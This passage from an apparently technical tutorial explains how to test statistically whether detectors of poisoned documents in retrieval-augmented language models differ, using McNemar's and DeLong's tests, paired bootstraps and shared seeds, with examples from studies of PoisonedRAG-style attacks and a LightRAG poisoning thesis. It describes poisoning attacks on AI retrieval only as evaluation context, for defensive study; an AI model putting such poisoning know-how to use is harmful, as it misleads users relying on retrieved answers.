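Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of clusters on a benchmark of school mathematics problems, many of which are variants of the same templates. Over repeated draws of 100 problems from 100 templates, a language model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the model's score on the whole collection only 51% of the time.

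The value of ρ was 0.74 for these templates but only about 0.04 for programming tasks grouped by software project, so an evaluator can't reuse a value from a different kind of test. Qiu estimated ρ from separate data of the same kind and widened the ordinary intervals by a factor of the square root of 1 + (k − 1)ρ. This restored their coverage to 93–98% on the mathematics problems. An evaluator of a RAG filter could estimate ρ the same way from earlier tests with the same attack, as long as the target questions are different.

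Another remedy is to bootstrap whole clusters. The evaluator draws target questions with replacement and keeps all the poisoned and clean documents for each one. This also works for the AUROC. *Fallopian Tube Cytology for Exploratory Detection of Adnexal Malignancy*, for example, resamples whole patients because each contributed several samples. But the method needs enough clusters. In Qiu's tests, intervals from such a bootstrap had 85% coverage with ten templates, 53% with two software projects and 0% with one. Coverage was 0% with one project because every resample of a single cluster is the same.

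### Why beating chance proves little

A small p-value against chance is evidence only that a detector does better than guessing. The word counter from the previous section also ranked 21 of 24 pairs correctly, so it has the same one-sided p-value of 0.033 as the example detector.

To test their ten-gene blood signature for sepsis, Kolev and colleagues shuffled the labels 1,000 times and repeated the whole gene selection procedure each time. No shuffle matched the real AUROC of 1.000. They then replaced the selected genes with ten random ones, 2,000 times, and one random set in eight matched it. Age and sex alone gave an AUROC of 0.884, because the healthy people also differed from the patients in these respects. The difference between the groups was real, but the choice of genes hardly mattered.

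A p-value can also become very small just because the sample is large, as in the earlier example with a hundred documents. *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs* (Gerami, Faghih and Duraiswami, 2026) proposes an Influence Score for finding the retrieved document that shaped an answer. The language model answers a question repeatedly, and the researchers measure how much the meanings of its answers vary. A document's score is the variation with all the retrieved documents minus the variation with that document alone, so a document that produces consistent answers by itself scores high.

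In their test, one of five retrieved documents was poisoned, and they collected 1,000 wrong answers for each of three sets of questions. The poisoned document had the highest score in 86% of cases. Choosing at random would find it in 20%. With 3,000 answers, the test statistic is

z = (0.86 − 0.20) / √(0.20 × 0.80/3,000) = 90.4.

The result is 90 standard errors above chance, mostly because the sample is large and random guessing is easy to beat. If the method had found the poisoned document in only 22% of cases, the two-sided p-value would still have been 0.006.

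Gerami and colleagues also tested a much stronger baseline, in which they asked the language model to name the document it had mainly relied on. This found the poisoned document in 73–87% of cases, depending on the model and the questions, compared with 77–92% for the Influence Score. The averages over the nine combinations were 82% for the request and 86% for the score. The same calculation as above would give the request a z of about 85.

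The interval of plus or minus 1.24 points around 86% covers only the chance variation from drawing 3,000 answers from this mixture of models and questions. Changing the model or question set moved the result by up to 15 points. The results for one of the nine combinations also contain an error, since the poisoned document is reported as ranking first in 87% of cases but among the top two in only 85%.

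None of these figures shows how well the score would work as a filter. Gerami and colleagues included only wrong answers with exactly one poisoned document among the five, and an operator wouldn't know which answers those are. Some document always has the highest score, so a filter that dropped it would remove one of the five clean documents whenever nothing was poisoned. For tracing a known wrong answer to its source, the score was between 1 and 7 points better than asking the model. Whether that advantage would recur depends on how often the two methods disagreed about the same answers, which the z of 90.4 doesn't measure.

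## Comparing two detectors on the same documents

Evaluators usually compare two detectors by running both on the same test documents, so neither benefits from an easier set. This also makes their results correlated across test sets, which separate confidence intervals don't account for.

Suppose two new detectors, A and B, each with a fixed threshold, are run on the same 100 poisoned documents. A catches 80 and B catches 72. The 95% Wilson intervals are 71% to 87% for A and 63% to 80% for B. The intervals overlap, but A may still be reliably better than B.

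Some poisoned documents are hard for almost any detector, such as a short, fluent passage that doesn't repeat the user's question. If A and B made their errors independently, both would miss about 0.20 × 0.28 × 100, or 6, of the documents. Two detectors that rely on similar signals might both miss 18. A new sample with more of these hard documents would lower both TPRs and could leave the gap between them almost unchanged. In general,

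variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance.

The covariance measures how much the two results move together, and neither detector's own interval contains it.

Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is a poor test of whether detectors differ, even when the detectors are run on separate documents. If both estimates have a standard error of s, their 95% intervals overlap until the estimates are 3.92s apart, but a difference of 2.77s is significant at the 0.05 level. If the estimates have a positive covariance, an even smaller difference is significant. When two such intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant, because the standard error of a difference is never larger than the sum of the two standard errors.

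### McNemar's test at fixed thresholds

To compare A and B properly, we need to know which documents each one caught. Suppose the results were:

| | B catches | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catches | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| A misses | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

The detectors agree on 88 documents, so only the other 12 help to compare them. If the detectors' true TPRs were equal, each of these 12 would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. McNemar's test calculates the probability that the split would then be at least as uneven as the observed 10 to 2. Twelve tosses have 4,096 possible sequences, of which 1 + 12 + 66 = 79 contain at most two wins for B. Doubling 79/4,096 to include equally uneven splits in B's favour gives a two-sided p-value of 0.039.

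An ordinary test for two separate samples uses only the totals of 80 and 72, and gives a p-value of about 0.19. The totals don't determine the result of the paired test, because other splits produce the same totals:

| Caught by both | Only A | Only B | Neither | McNemar p-value | 95% interval for A's TPR minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10 | 2 | 18 | 0.039 | 1 to 15 points |
| 56 | 24 | 16 | 4 | 0.27 | −4 to 20 points |

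A is eight documents ahead in both rows. In the second row the detectors disagree on 40 documents, and a lead of eight is unremarkable in 40 coin tosses. For the intervals, let b be the number only A catches, c the number only B catches and n the number of poisoned documents. The standard error of the difference is

√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n,

which is 3.4 percentage points in the first row and 6.3 in the second. An evaluation that publishes only the two TPRs therefore leaves readers unable to run the test. It should also publish b and c, or each detector's decision on every document.

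### Why clean documents need their own test

A might catch more poisoned documents only because its threshold is lower. Suppose the test also includes 1,000 clean documents, of which A flags 20 and B flags 10. Nine of these are the same documents, so A alone flags 11 and B alone flags one. McNemar's test gives p = 0.006 for this difference. A has both a higher TPR and a higher FPR, so which detector is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how common poisoned documents are.

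Combining all 1,100 documents into one test of accuracy would hide both differences. A alone is right about 10 poisoned documents and one clean one, 11 in total. B alone is right about two poisoned documents and 11 clean ones, 13 in total. The combined test's p-value is 0.84, although the detectors differ significantly on each kind of document.

Kumar and Sahaym recommend comparing detectors at the same FPR, or across a range of stated costs, and never at each system's own threshold. If the thresholds can't change, the evaluator should report the paired differences in TPR and FPR side by side.

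A defence can also have a very small p-value on one outcome and a bad result on another. The master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested a three-layer defence on a RAG system that answers questions about UK building regulations. The system uses LightRAG, which retrieves both passages of text and facts from an automatically built graph. The full defence reduced the attack success rate from 15.7% of answers to the poisoned questions to zero. The thesis then compared the defended and undefended systems using the majority outcome of three runs for each question. They differed on 11 questions, all in favour of the defence, which gave a one-sided p-value of 0.0005. But the defended system refused to answer most of the poisoned questions. It gave correct answers 16.7% of the time, compared with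 42.1% without any defence.

### DeLong's test for two AUROCs

McNemar's test compares decisions. DeLong's test compares two AUROCs measured on the same documents, using the placement values from the previous section.

Suppose a second detector ranks the original ten documents in the order P C P C P C P C C C. Within each class, it keeps the documents in the same order as the example detector. It ranks 18 of the 24 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.875 for the example detector.

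| Document, with the example detector's score | Example detector's placement value | Second detector's placement value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| poisoned, 0.95 | 6/6 | 6/6 | 0 |
| poisoned, 0.90 | 6/6 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| poisoned, 0.70 | 5/6 | 4/6 | 1/6 |
| poisoned, 0.40 | 4/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 |
| clean, 0.80 | 2/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| clean, 0.50 | 3/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| clean, 0.30 | 4/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
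| clean (three documents), 0.20 to 0.05 | 4/4 each | 4/4 each | 0 |

The test then has four steps:

1. Calculate the variance of each AUROC from its own placement values. The results are 0.0137 for the example detector and 0.0282 for the second.
2. Calculate the covariance. For each poisoned document, multiply the two placement values' deviations from their averages. Add the products and divide by one less than the number of poisoned documents, which gives 0.0324. The same calculation for the clean documents gives 0.0625. The covariance of the AUROCs is 0.0324/4 + 0.0625/6 = 0.0185.
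3. Combine them into the variance of the difference, 0.0137 + 0.0282 − 2 × 0.0185 = 0.0049. Its square root, 0.070, is the standard error.
4. Divide the difference in AUROC by this standard error. The result is z = 0.125/0.070 = 1.79, and the normal distribution gives a two-sided p-value of 0.073.

Treating the last column as placement values and calculating its variance gives the same standard error directly. Without the covariance, the standard error would be 0.205 and the p-value would be 0.54.

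Robin and colleagues give a real example of how the covariance affects the p-value. They applied three smoothing methods to one ROC curve and tested each smoothed curve against the original. One method lowered the area by 5.1 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.0006. Another lowered it by only 1.5 points, but with a p-value of 0.0000006, because that curve varied much more closely with the original.

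### When DeLong's test applies

DeLong's test for comparing two AUROCs, like the standard error of a single AUROC, requires fixed detectors and independent test documents that played no part in training. Chen and colleagues simulated these conditions with 50 to 200 cases in each class. When two models were equally good, the test found a significant difference close to 5% of the time, which is the intended rate.

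The normal approximation in the last step is unreliable when either class is tiny, so the p-value of 0.073 from ten documents is only a rough guide. If both detectors rank every document perfectly, the difference and its standard error are zero and the test gives no result. The test also does not account for clustering, so its standard error is usually too small when each question has several poisoned passages.

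Nested models, in which one model uses all the inputs of the other plus some new ones, are also difficult to compare. An example is a perplexity detector and the same detector with document length added. Earlier simulations found DeLong's test much less likely than two other tests to detect a useful new input, and one team concluded that comparing AUROCs was statistically inferior to using those tests. Chen and colleagues reply that those simulations misused DeLong's test by training and testing the models on the same data.

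The test is valid for nested models on independent test data. But it compares the two detectors as trained, so it doesn't establish whether document length carries useful information. An informative new input can still fail to improve a detector trained on few examples. If training gives the new input no weight, the two detectors rank the documents identically, and the test statistic is again zero divided by zero.

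### The paired bootstrap

DeLong's formula doesn't cover partial areas or the TPR at a fixed FPR. A paired bootstrap can compare two detectors on either of these, or on almost any other measure:

1. Draw as many poisoned documents as the test set contains, with replacement, and do the same for the clean documents.
2. For every document drawn, take the scores from both detectors.
3. Calculate the chosen measure for each detector on this new set, and subtract one result from the other.
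4. Repeat these steps thousands of times and record the differences.
5. Report the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the differences as a 95% interval.

The second step makes the bootstrap paired. Drawing a separate sample for each detector would lose the covariance. Robin and colleagues obtain a p-value by dividing the observed difference by the standard deviation of the resampled differences and treating the ratio as a z statistic. They find that 2,000 repetitions determine only the first significant digit of an interval's limits, and that 10,000 give a fair estimate of the second.

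For the TPR at a fixed FPR, the third step has to include choosing the threshold. In each resample, the evaluator finds the threshold that gives each detector the chosen FPR, such as 1%, on the resampled clean documents, then applies it to the resampled poisoned ones. Reusing the original thresholds would ignore the uncertainty that comes from estimating them from a few high-scoring clean documents.

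Error in estimating the threshold can matter more than the sampling of the poisoned documents. Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 for clean documents and 2.5 for poisoned ones. Its TPR at an FPR of 1% is 57%. With 100 poisoned documents, the standard error of the TPR is 5.0 percentage points if the threshold is known. If the evaluator estimates the threshold from 500 clean documents, the standard error rises to about 8.2 points, because the ROC curve is steep there and each point of error in the FPR moves the TPR by nearly 15 points. Only five clean documents lie above the estimated threshold, so even a bootstrap interval is rough.

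The evaluator should keep the thresholds fixed if they were chosen on a separate calibration set before the test and the question is how those particular thresholds perform. McNemar's test also applies in that case. To estimate how the whole procedure, including calibration, would perform, the evaluator must also resample the calibration set.

### The paired permutation test

A permutation test asks how often a difference this large would occur if the two detectors were interchangeable. Their scores may be on different scales, so the test uses ranks:

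1. Replace each detector's scores with ranks from lowest to highest.
2. For each document, toss a coin, and if it lands heads, swap the two detectors' ranks for that document.
3. Recalculate both AUROCs and their difference.
4. Repeat thousands of times, or go through every combination of swaps if there are few.
5. Report the share of repetitions with a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction.

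When the detectors give only yes-or-no verdicts, this permutation test becomes McNemar's test. Swapping two identical verdicts changes nothing, so the result depends only on the documents where the detectors disagree. If the detectors are equally accurate, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one.

The two detectors in the DeLong example give different ranks to six of the ten documents, so there are 64 combinations of swaps. Only two of them produce a difference as large as 0.125, so the p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. But swapping often gives a poisoned and a clean document the same rank, and this calculation counts each such tie as half a correct pair. Breaking the ties at random instead raises the p-value to 0.105. DeLong's test gives 0.073, so with only ten documents, the choice among three reasonable tests can decide whether the p-value falls below the 0.05 cut-off.

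Detectors with equal AUROCs are not always interchangeable. Robin and colleagues compared a neurological rating scale with a blood protein as predictors of poor recovery in 141 stroke patients. At FPRs up to 10%, the range relevant to their purpose, the partial areas under the ROC curves were almost equal (p = 0.8). A permutation test on the whole curves gave p = 0.004, because the rating scale was much better at TPRs above 90%. The results don't conflict, because the first test covers only low FPRs and the second covers the whole curve. An operator with a strict limit on false alarms needs the first comparison.

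The paired bootstrap is therefore the better choice for comparing TPR at a fixed FPR. It tests the quantity the operator cares about and gives an interval for the size of the difference, while the permutation test gives only a p-value for the hypothesis that the two detectors are interchangeable.

### Resampling questions instead of documents

Bootstrapping whole clusters also works for paired comparisons, and Kumar and Sahaym provide a good model. In each of 1,000 resamples, they drew 40 questions with replacement from their 40 evaluation questions and included the results from all five seeds for each question drawn. They used the same draw for both detectors and calculated the difference between them.

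They compared every detector with one fixed reference, their own scorer at a threshold of 0.5. These are some of the results for the PoisonedRAG attack on legal contracts, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Detector | Miss rate minus the reference's | FPR minus the reference's |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | +54.9 (41.8 to 67.0) | −5.9 (−14.8 to 0.0) |
| RAGuard | +7.6 (2.8 to 13.8) | +4.9 (−5.8 to 15.5) |
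| TrustRAG's first stage | +0.2 (−0.4 to 1.0) | +8.8 (−4.2 to 21.1) |
| RAGDefender | +33.7 (26.2 to 39.6) | −2.9 (−12.7 to 5.2) |

RAGuard missed more poisoned documents than the reference, and the difference is too large to attribute to the choice of questions. The intervals for the FPR are much less informative. TrustRAG's FPR could be anywhere from 4 points lower than the reference's to 21 points higher.

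The first row shows how clustering makes the intervals so wide. Perplexity raised no false alarms, and the reference flagged 5.9% of clean documents, or about six of roughly 100. An upper limit of 0.0 means that at least 2.5% of the resamples contained none of those six. That would be unlikely unless the false alarms all came from three or fewer of the 40 questions.

Treating the six disagreements as independent would give a McNemar p-value of 0.03. If they came from three questions, the evaluator should instead use a permutation test that swaps the detectors' results for a whole question at a time. Three questions allow only eight combinations of swaps, so the two-sided p-value could not be below 0.25.

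### Comparisons across cross-validation folds

A different kind of dependence arises when researchers compare methods by cross-validation. If they split the data into ten parts, called folds, and use each once as the test set, they get ten differences in performance. An ordinary paired test is unsuitable here because it assumes that these differences are independent.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, examined how often researchers do this. They found 1,875 studies that compared the performance of models, published between June 2020 and June 2025 in journals with an impact factor of at least 15. Over half gave no clear statistical test or confidence interval for the comparison. Only 210 applied a test to results from folds and described it clearly enough to assess. Of those, 204 (97%) used a test that treats the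 folds as independent.

The folds are not independent, because any two training sets share most of their data and each test fold is part of the training data for all the others. The most common invalid choices were the paired t-test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which replaces the differences with ranks. To measure how often these tests give false positives, Zeng and colleagues trained two copies of a model on the same data after scrambling an equal share of the labels independently for each copy, so neither had a true advantage. Across 420 scenarios, the two tests gave a significant difference about 19% of the time at the 0.05 level. When they repeated the cross-validation 30 times with new folds, the rate rose to 77%.

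A short calculation explains the pattern. If K differences have a correlation of ρ with one another, the paired t-test underestimates the variance of their average by a factor of

[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / (1 − ρ).

With ten folds and a correlation of 0.1 between the differences, the t-test underestimates the variance of the mean difference by a factor of 2.1 and gives a falsely significant result about 15% of the time. Thirty repetitions produce 300 differences. If the correlation stayed at 0.1, the factor would be 34 and the error rate 74%, because the extra repetitions add almost no new information but the test treats all 300 differences as independent.

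DeLong's test has the same fault when researchers apply it to scores collected across folds. It wrongly found a difference 21% of the time with one round of cross-validation and 77% of the time with 30 rounds.

A valid test has to account for the correlation, which can't be estimated from the ten differences alone. The corrected resampled t-test assumes that the correlation equals the share of data in each test fold. In one set of simulations with ten folds, its false positive rate was significantly above 5% in 44% of scenarios, although it performed well in another set. Zeng and colleagues' test, SHARP, splits the data into two halves and runs cross-validation separately in each. Because the halves share no data, comparing their results shows how much the results vary. SHARP kept its false positive rate close to 5% and detected true differences more often than the older tests that also stayed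 close to 5%. But it trains each model on only half the data, and a different model might be better with the full dataset.

A study's conclusion can be right even if its test was invalid, since a large difference may remain significant under a valid test. The survey's findings also don't apply to the main case here, in which two trained detectors score the same separate set of independent test documents. Paired tests across those documents are valid.

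### Many comparisons

About one in twenty comparisons of equally good detectors gives a p-value below 0.05 by chance. In ten independent comparisons, the chance of at least one such p-value is 40%. Holm's correction limits the chance of any false finding across all the comparisons to 5%. The evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

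Suppose an evaluator compares A with four other detectors, including B, and gets p-values of 0.010, 0.015, 0.039 and 0.30. The limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first two comparisons pass. The third, the comparison with B, fails, so the procedure stops. The simpler Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with 0.0125, so only the first comparison would pass.

The number of comparisons depends on the question. Comparing all fifteen detectors in Liu's study with one another would take 105 tests, and the smallest p-value would have to be at most about 0.0005 for any difference to be significant. To reach that in McNemar's test, two detectors would have to disagree on at least 13 documents, even if every disagreement favoured the same detector. Comparing one detector, chosen beforehand, with the other 14 would lower the minimum to ten.

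The thesis applied Holm's method to a family of seven main tests. Five were chosen before any attack ran, and the other two were added after the second attack was designed. One of the added tests examined the prediction that poisoning the graph would succeed more often than poisoning the text. Instead, text attacks succeeded on 33 of 150 questions and graph attacks on 22. Only the text attack succeeded on 20 questions, and only the graph attack succeeded on nine. A one-sided test in this unexpected direction gives p = 0.031, which looks significant by itself. But it is above the first Holm limit of 0.05/7, or 0.0071, and the thesis reports only that the data did not support the prediction.

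### How large a difference a paired test can find

The power of a test is its chance of finding a significant result when a true difference of a given size exists. In McNemar's test, power depends heavily on how often the detectors disagree. If A alone truly catches 10% of poisoned documents and B alone catches 2%, a test with 100 documents has a power of only 56%. The p-value of 0.039 in the first example was therefore partly luck. By the usual approximation, 80% power requires about 145 documents. If the true shares were 24% and 16%, the difference in TPR would still be 8 points, but the evaluator would need about 490 documents for the same power.

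The exact test also has a minimum number of disagreements. In an experiment with 72 poisoned questions, He calculates that a paired test needs a gain of at least five questions, or 6.9 percentage points, to reach significance. Five is the minimum for a one-sided test with no losses, where the p-value is 1/32, or 0.031. Losses raise the requirement:

| Questions lost | Questions gained for one-sided p below 0.05 | Questions gained for two-sided p below 0.05 |
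|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 |

These counts don't depend on the number of questions. With 720 questions, the minimum gain would still be five, a difference of only 0.7 points.

The 72-question comparison covered an ordinary attack and three versions designed to evade the defence. Against the full defence, none of the four attacks succeeded in most of its runs on any question. Because their outcomes did not differ on any question, the test could not have shown a difference between them. In an earlier comparison without the defence, one version did significantly worse than the ordinary attack. It failed on ten questions where the ordinary attack succeeded, and the reverse never happened (p = 0.002). But for eight of those ten questions, it had produced no poisoned text. On the 32 questions it could attack, the p-value was 0.50.

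A system's own instability can change results by more than the smallest gain a test can detect. In the thesis, restarting the system between batches of runs changed the results on 8 of the 72 questions. The ordinary attack was therefore run again in the same batch as the versions being compared.

### Why a non-significant result does not show equality

A large p-value can come from two equally good detectors or from a test too small to tell them apart. The confidence interval for the difference helps distinguish these cases. One experiment compared false values that loosened a building rule with ones that tightened it, on 127 matched pairs. Both kinds succeeded 18.1% of the time. Each kind was the only one to succeed on ten pairs, so the p-value was 1.000, the highest possible. Yet the 95% interval for the difference ran from −7.3 to +7.4 percentage points, so either kind could be several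 points more effective.

Before testing whether two detectors are equivalent, an evaluator has to choose a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in use. The usual method runs two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin, which is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. This can require a large test set. If two detectors have the same true TPR and disagree on 12% of poisoned documents, an evaluator needs about 1,140 poisoned documents for an 80% chance of showing that their TPRs differ by less than 3 percentage points.

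Evaluators often use a non-inferiority test to rule out a difference in only one direction, for instance to show that a cheaper detector isn't much worse than the current one. One study used this test, with a margin of 5 points, to check whether a layer that filters retrieved text made answers less accurate when there was no poison. In one version of the layer, accuracy didn't change, and the lower limit of the one-sided 95% interval was −4.64 points, so the layer passed by only 0.36 points. Another version, which used a different search path through the graph, lowered accuracy by 32 points.

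## Random seeds and why to pair them

McNemar's and DeLong's tests treat both trained detectors as fixed. They can show that one detector beats the other on documents of a certain kind, but not that it would do so again if both were retrained. A paper that proposes a detection method needs evidence that the advantage persists after retraining, which comes from repeating the experiment with different seeds.

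### What a seed can change

A detector experiment can involve at least five kinds of random choice:

| Random choice | What changes with the seed | Can two detectors share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | the initial weights and the order of the training examples | the order, but the weights only if both have the same architecture |
| Reference examples | the known clean and malicious texts with which a detector compares new ones | yes, if both use such examples |
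| Poisoned documents | the texts that the attack program writes, or the sample taken from a larger collection | yes |
| Calibration split | the clean documents that set the threshold | yes |
| Model sampling | the words that a language model picks at random when it judges a document | rarely |

One seed often controls several random choices. MTK is a jailbreak detector that compares prompts with 1,600 reference prompts. In its released code, the same seed determines the reference prompts, the attack prompts used in the test, and the isolation forest, a set of randomly grown decision trees that produces the final score. If the result changes with the seed, any of the three could be the cause.

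In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues measured sources of variance on five learning tasks, such as classifying images and judging the sentiment of film reviews. They varied each source 200 times while keeping the others fixed. Drawing different training and test data from the same collection caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights usually caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the training examples. The random search for good training settings, such as the learning rate, caused about as much variance as the initial weights.

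Many experiments vary only the initial weights, which makes their runs more alike than independent runs. The earlier formula for passages written for the same question also applies to these runs. If the correlation between runs is 0.5, averaging even a thousand of them is no more precise than averaging two independent ones. In experiments, Bouthillier and colleagues found that on the task where varying only the initial weights worked best, averaging many such runs was about as precise as averaging two runs in which everything varied.

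### How pairing works

To pair detectors A and B, the evaluator runs both with the same set of seeds. For each seed, both detectors get the same poisoned documents, calibration split and anything else they can share. The evaluator then subtracts B's result from A's for each seed and analyses the differences.

Giving two programs the same seed does not guarantee that they make the same random choices. If A's program draws random weights before it splits the documents and B's program splits them first, seed 7 will give the two detectors different splits. It is safer to draw each split once, save the list of documents and load it into both programs.

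The benefit depends on how the two results vary together. For one seed, let a and b be the amounts by which A's and B's results differ from their long-run averages. The difference between the detectors then deviates from its own average by a − b, and

(a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab.

Averaged over many seeds, a² becomes A's variance sA², b² becomes B's variance sB², and ab becomes the covariance, which equals ρ × sA × sB. Here ρ is the correlation between A's and B's results across seeds. With n independent seeds, the variance of the mean difference is therefore

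(sA² + sB² − 2ρ × sA × sB)/n.

If each detector had its own separate seeds, the last term would be zero. For two detectors whose AUROCs both have a standard deviation of 0.03 across seeds, five shared seeds would give these results:

| Correlation ρ | Standard error of the mean difference | Separate seeds per detector for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.006 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.013 | 10 |
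| 0 | 0.019 | 5 |
| −0.5 | 0.023 | 3 to 4 |

The correlation is positive when a seed that is bad for A is also bad for B, for instance because it draws an unrepresentative training sample for both. It is near zero when the seed sets only the initial weights of two unrelated networks. It can also be negative. Suppose each seed draws a different mixture of garbled and fluent poisoned documents, and A is good at finding garbled ones while B is good at finding fluent ones. A seed that draws many fluent documents would then lower A's result and raise B's, so sharing seeds would make the estimated difference between them less precise.

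With few seeds, pairing makes the confidence interval slightly wider if the correlation is zero. A paired t-test on five seeds has only four degrees of freedom, compared with eight for two separate groups of five, so its 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on each side instead of 2.31. The correlation has to reach about 0.3 before pairing five seeds shortens the interval on average.

Runs that share seeds need a paired analysis, whatever their correlation. An unpaired analysis makes the interval too wide if the correlation is positive and too narrow if it is negative.

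### A comparison with five seeds

Suppose an evaluator trains detection methods A and B with five shared seeds and gets these AUROCs:

| Seed | A | B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Mean | 0.906 | 0.886 | 0.020 |
| Standard deviation | 0.0270 | 0.0321 | 0.0071 |

Each method's AUROC varies by at least 0.07 across the seeds, much more than the average gap of 0.02 between the methods. An unpaired test includes this variation in the standard error of the gap, which is √[(0.0270² + 0.0321²)/5] = 0.0188. This gives a t of 0.020/0.0188, or about 1.1, and a p-value of 0.32. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.023 to 0.063.

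The paired test uses only the last column. Its standard error is 0.0071/√5 = 0.0032, so t is about 6.3 and the p-value is 0.003. The interval runs from 0.011 to 0.029. The correlation between the two methods is 0.986. Without pairing, the evaluator would need about 176 seeds per method to get the same standard error.

The t-test's p-value is so small partly because the test assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution, and five differences are too few to check this. An exact sign-flip test doesn't need that assumption. If A and B were interchangeable, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive, so all 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs would be equally likely. Only two patterns, all positive and all negative, give an average of at least 0.02 in either direction, so the two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625.

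With five seeds, the smallest possible p-value in this test is 2/32, or 0.0625, even if A wins by 0.30 every time. With six seeds the minimum is 2/64, or 0.031, so six is the fewest that can reach the 0.05 level. Comparing one method with four others under Holm's correction requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.0125, which takes at least eight seeds.

### How much pairing helped in an economic simulator

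*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, December 2025) measured the gain from pairing in an economic simulator, though not in detectors. The simulator, TaxAI, has a government and 100 households that learn by trial and error. Sharma compared governments that could pay a universal basic income with governments that could not, using 22 shared seeds and 44 runs, and repeated the comparison for three government goals: a larger economy, less inequality, or both.

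The correlations across seeds were high. For economic output they were between 0.917 and 0.993, depending on the goal, and for wealth inequality they were between 0.681 and 0.963. These are some of the estimated effects of the basic income when the government pursued both goals. Inequality is on the Gini scale, where 0 means that everyone has the same amount:

| Outcome | Effect | 95% interval, paired | 95% interval, ignoring the pairs |
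|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth inequality | −0.039 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 |
| Income inequality | −0.022 | −0.044 to just below 0 | −0.077 to 0.033 |
| Taxes as a share of output | 0.045 | 0.008 to 0.081 | −0.058 to 0.147 |

Both sets of intervals come from the same 44 runs, so the estimated effects are identical and only the uncertainty differs. For wealth inequality, the paired interval is 4.6 times narrower than the unpaired one. Without shared seeds, getting an equally narrow interval would take about 930 runs.

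Pairing helped less where the correlation was lower. With output as the only goal, the correlation for wealth inequality was 0.681, and pairing narrowed the interval by a factor of only 1.7, so the interval still included zero. Pairing also can't create an effect that isn't in the runs. When the government's only goal was less inequality, the paired interval for income inequality ran from −0.021 to 0.026, which includes zero, although Sharma writes that basic income reduced both wealth and income inequality under that goal.

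Sharma suggests that the correlations are high because the seed largely determines which of a few tax regimes the government learns, and the basic income changes that regime only slightly. Results from two versions of one detector, with and without an extra input, might also be highly correlated. A perplexity filter and a filter that looks for clusters of similar documents have much less in common, so an evaluator should estimate the correlation from the detectors' own runs.

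### Why seeds are not documents

The five-seed comparison does not show whether the difference would hold on new documents. Suppose every run used the same 50 poisoned and 50 clean documents. An AUROC of 0.90 then has a standard error of about 0.032 from the choice of documents alone, by the earlier calculation. If the two methods' document errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.032 × √(2 × 0.2), or 0.020.

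The standard error from the documents is 0.020, as large as the gap itself. The t of 6.3 is therefore strong evidence that A would beat B again on these 100 documents, but weak evidence that it would do so on another 100. Using 500 seeds would reduce the standard error due to seeds from 0.0032 to 0.0003, but would not reduce the standard error due to documents.

Some evaluators pool the results from all seeds and count each combination of seed and document as a separate observation, which overstates the amount of independent data. In one of the earlier paired examples, detector A alone caught 24 poisoned documents and detector B alone caught 16, for a McNemar p-value of 0.27. If the evaluator ran both detectors with five seeds and every decision stayed the same, the pooled counts would be 120 and 80, and the p-value would fall to about 0.006 even though the evaluator had tested no new documents.

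A small spread across seeds can also come from the design of the test. Kumar and Sahaym ran each condition with five seeds, but the retriever returned nearly the same documents every time. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of documents in both sets divided by the number in either, and found values between 0.909 and 1.000. With 400 documents per seed, any two seeds shared at least about 381. A detector with no random parts would give almost the same result on each seed, so its standard deviation would be close to zero whatever its accuracy on other questions.

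Kumar and Sahaym therefore warn that their spread across seeds does not measure precision, and they compute their intervals with the paired bootstrap over questions instead. That bootstrap never draws new seeds, so its intervals leave out the variation from further retraining, which may not be negligible for a trained detector. On the medical documents with shuffled padding, their scorer's miss rate at a 5% FPR averaged 32.1% over five seeds in one experiment and 28.0% over three seeds in another.

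### Measuring both kinds of variation

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, October 2026) separated the variation between seeds from the variation between test cases. The study trained simulated agents to find a ball in a small grid world called XLand-MiniGrid. It compared a neural network with memory to one without, using the same 30 seeds for both, and tested every trained agent on the same 64 maps, which correspond to a detector's test documents. It also replayed each trained agent three more times on every map, because the agents choose their moves partly at random.

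For the agent without memory, the variance of a single attempt at the task had four parts: 0.0032 from the seed, 0.0911 from the map, 0.0184 from particular combinations of seed and map, and 0.1313 from chance during play. With S seeds, M maps and one attempt on each, the variance of the average success rate is

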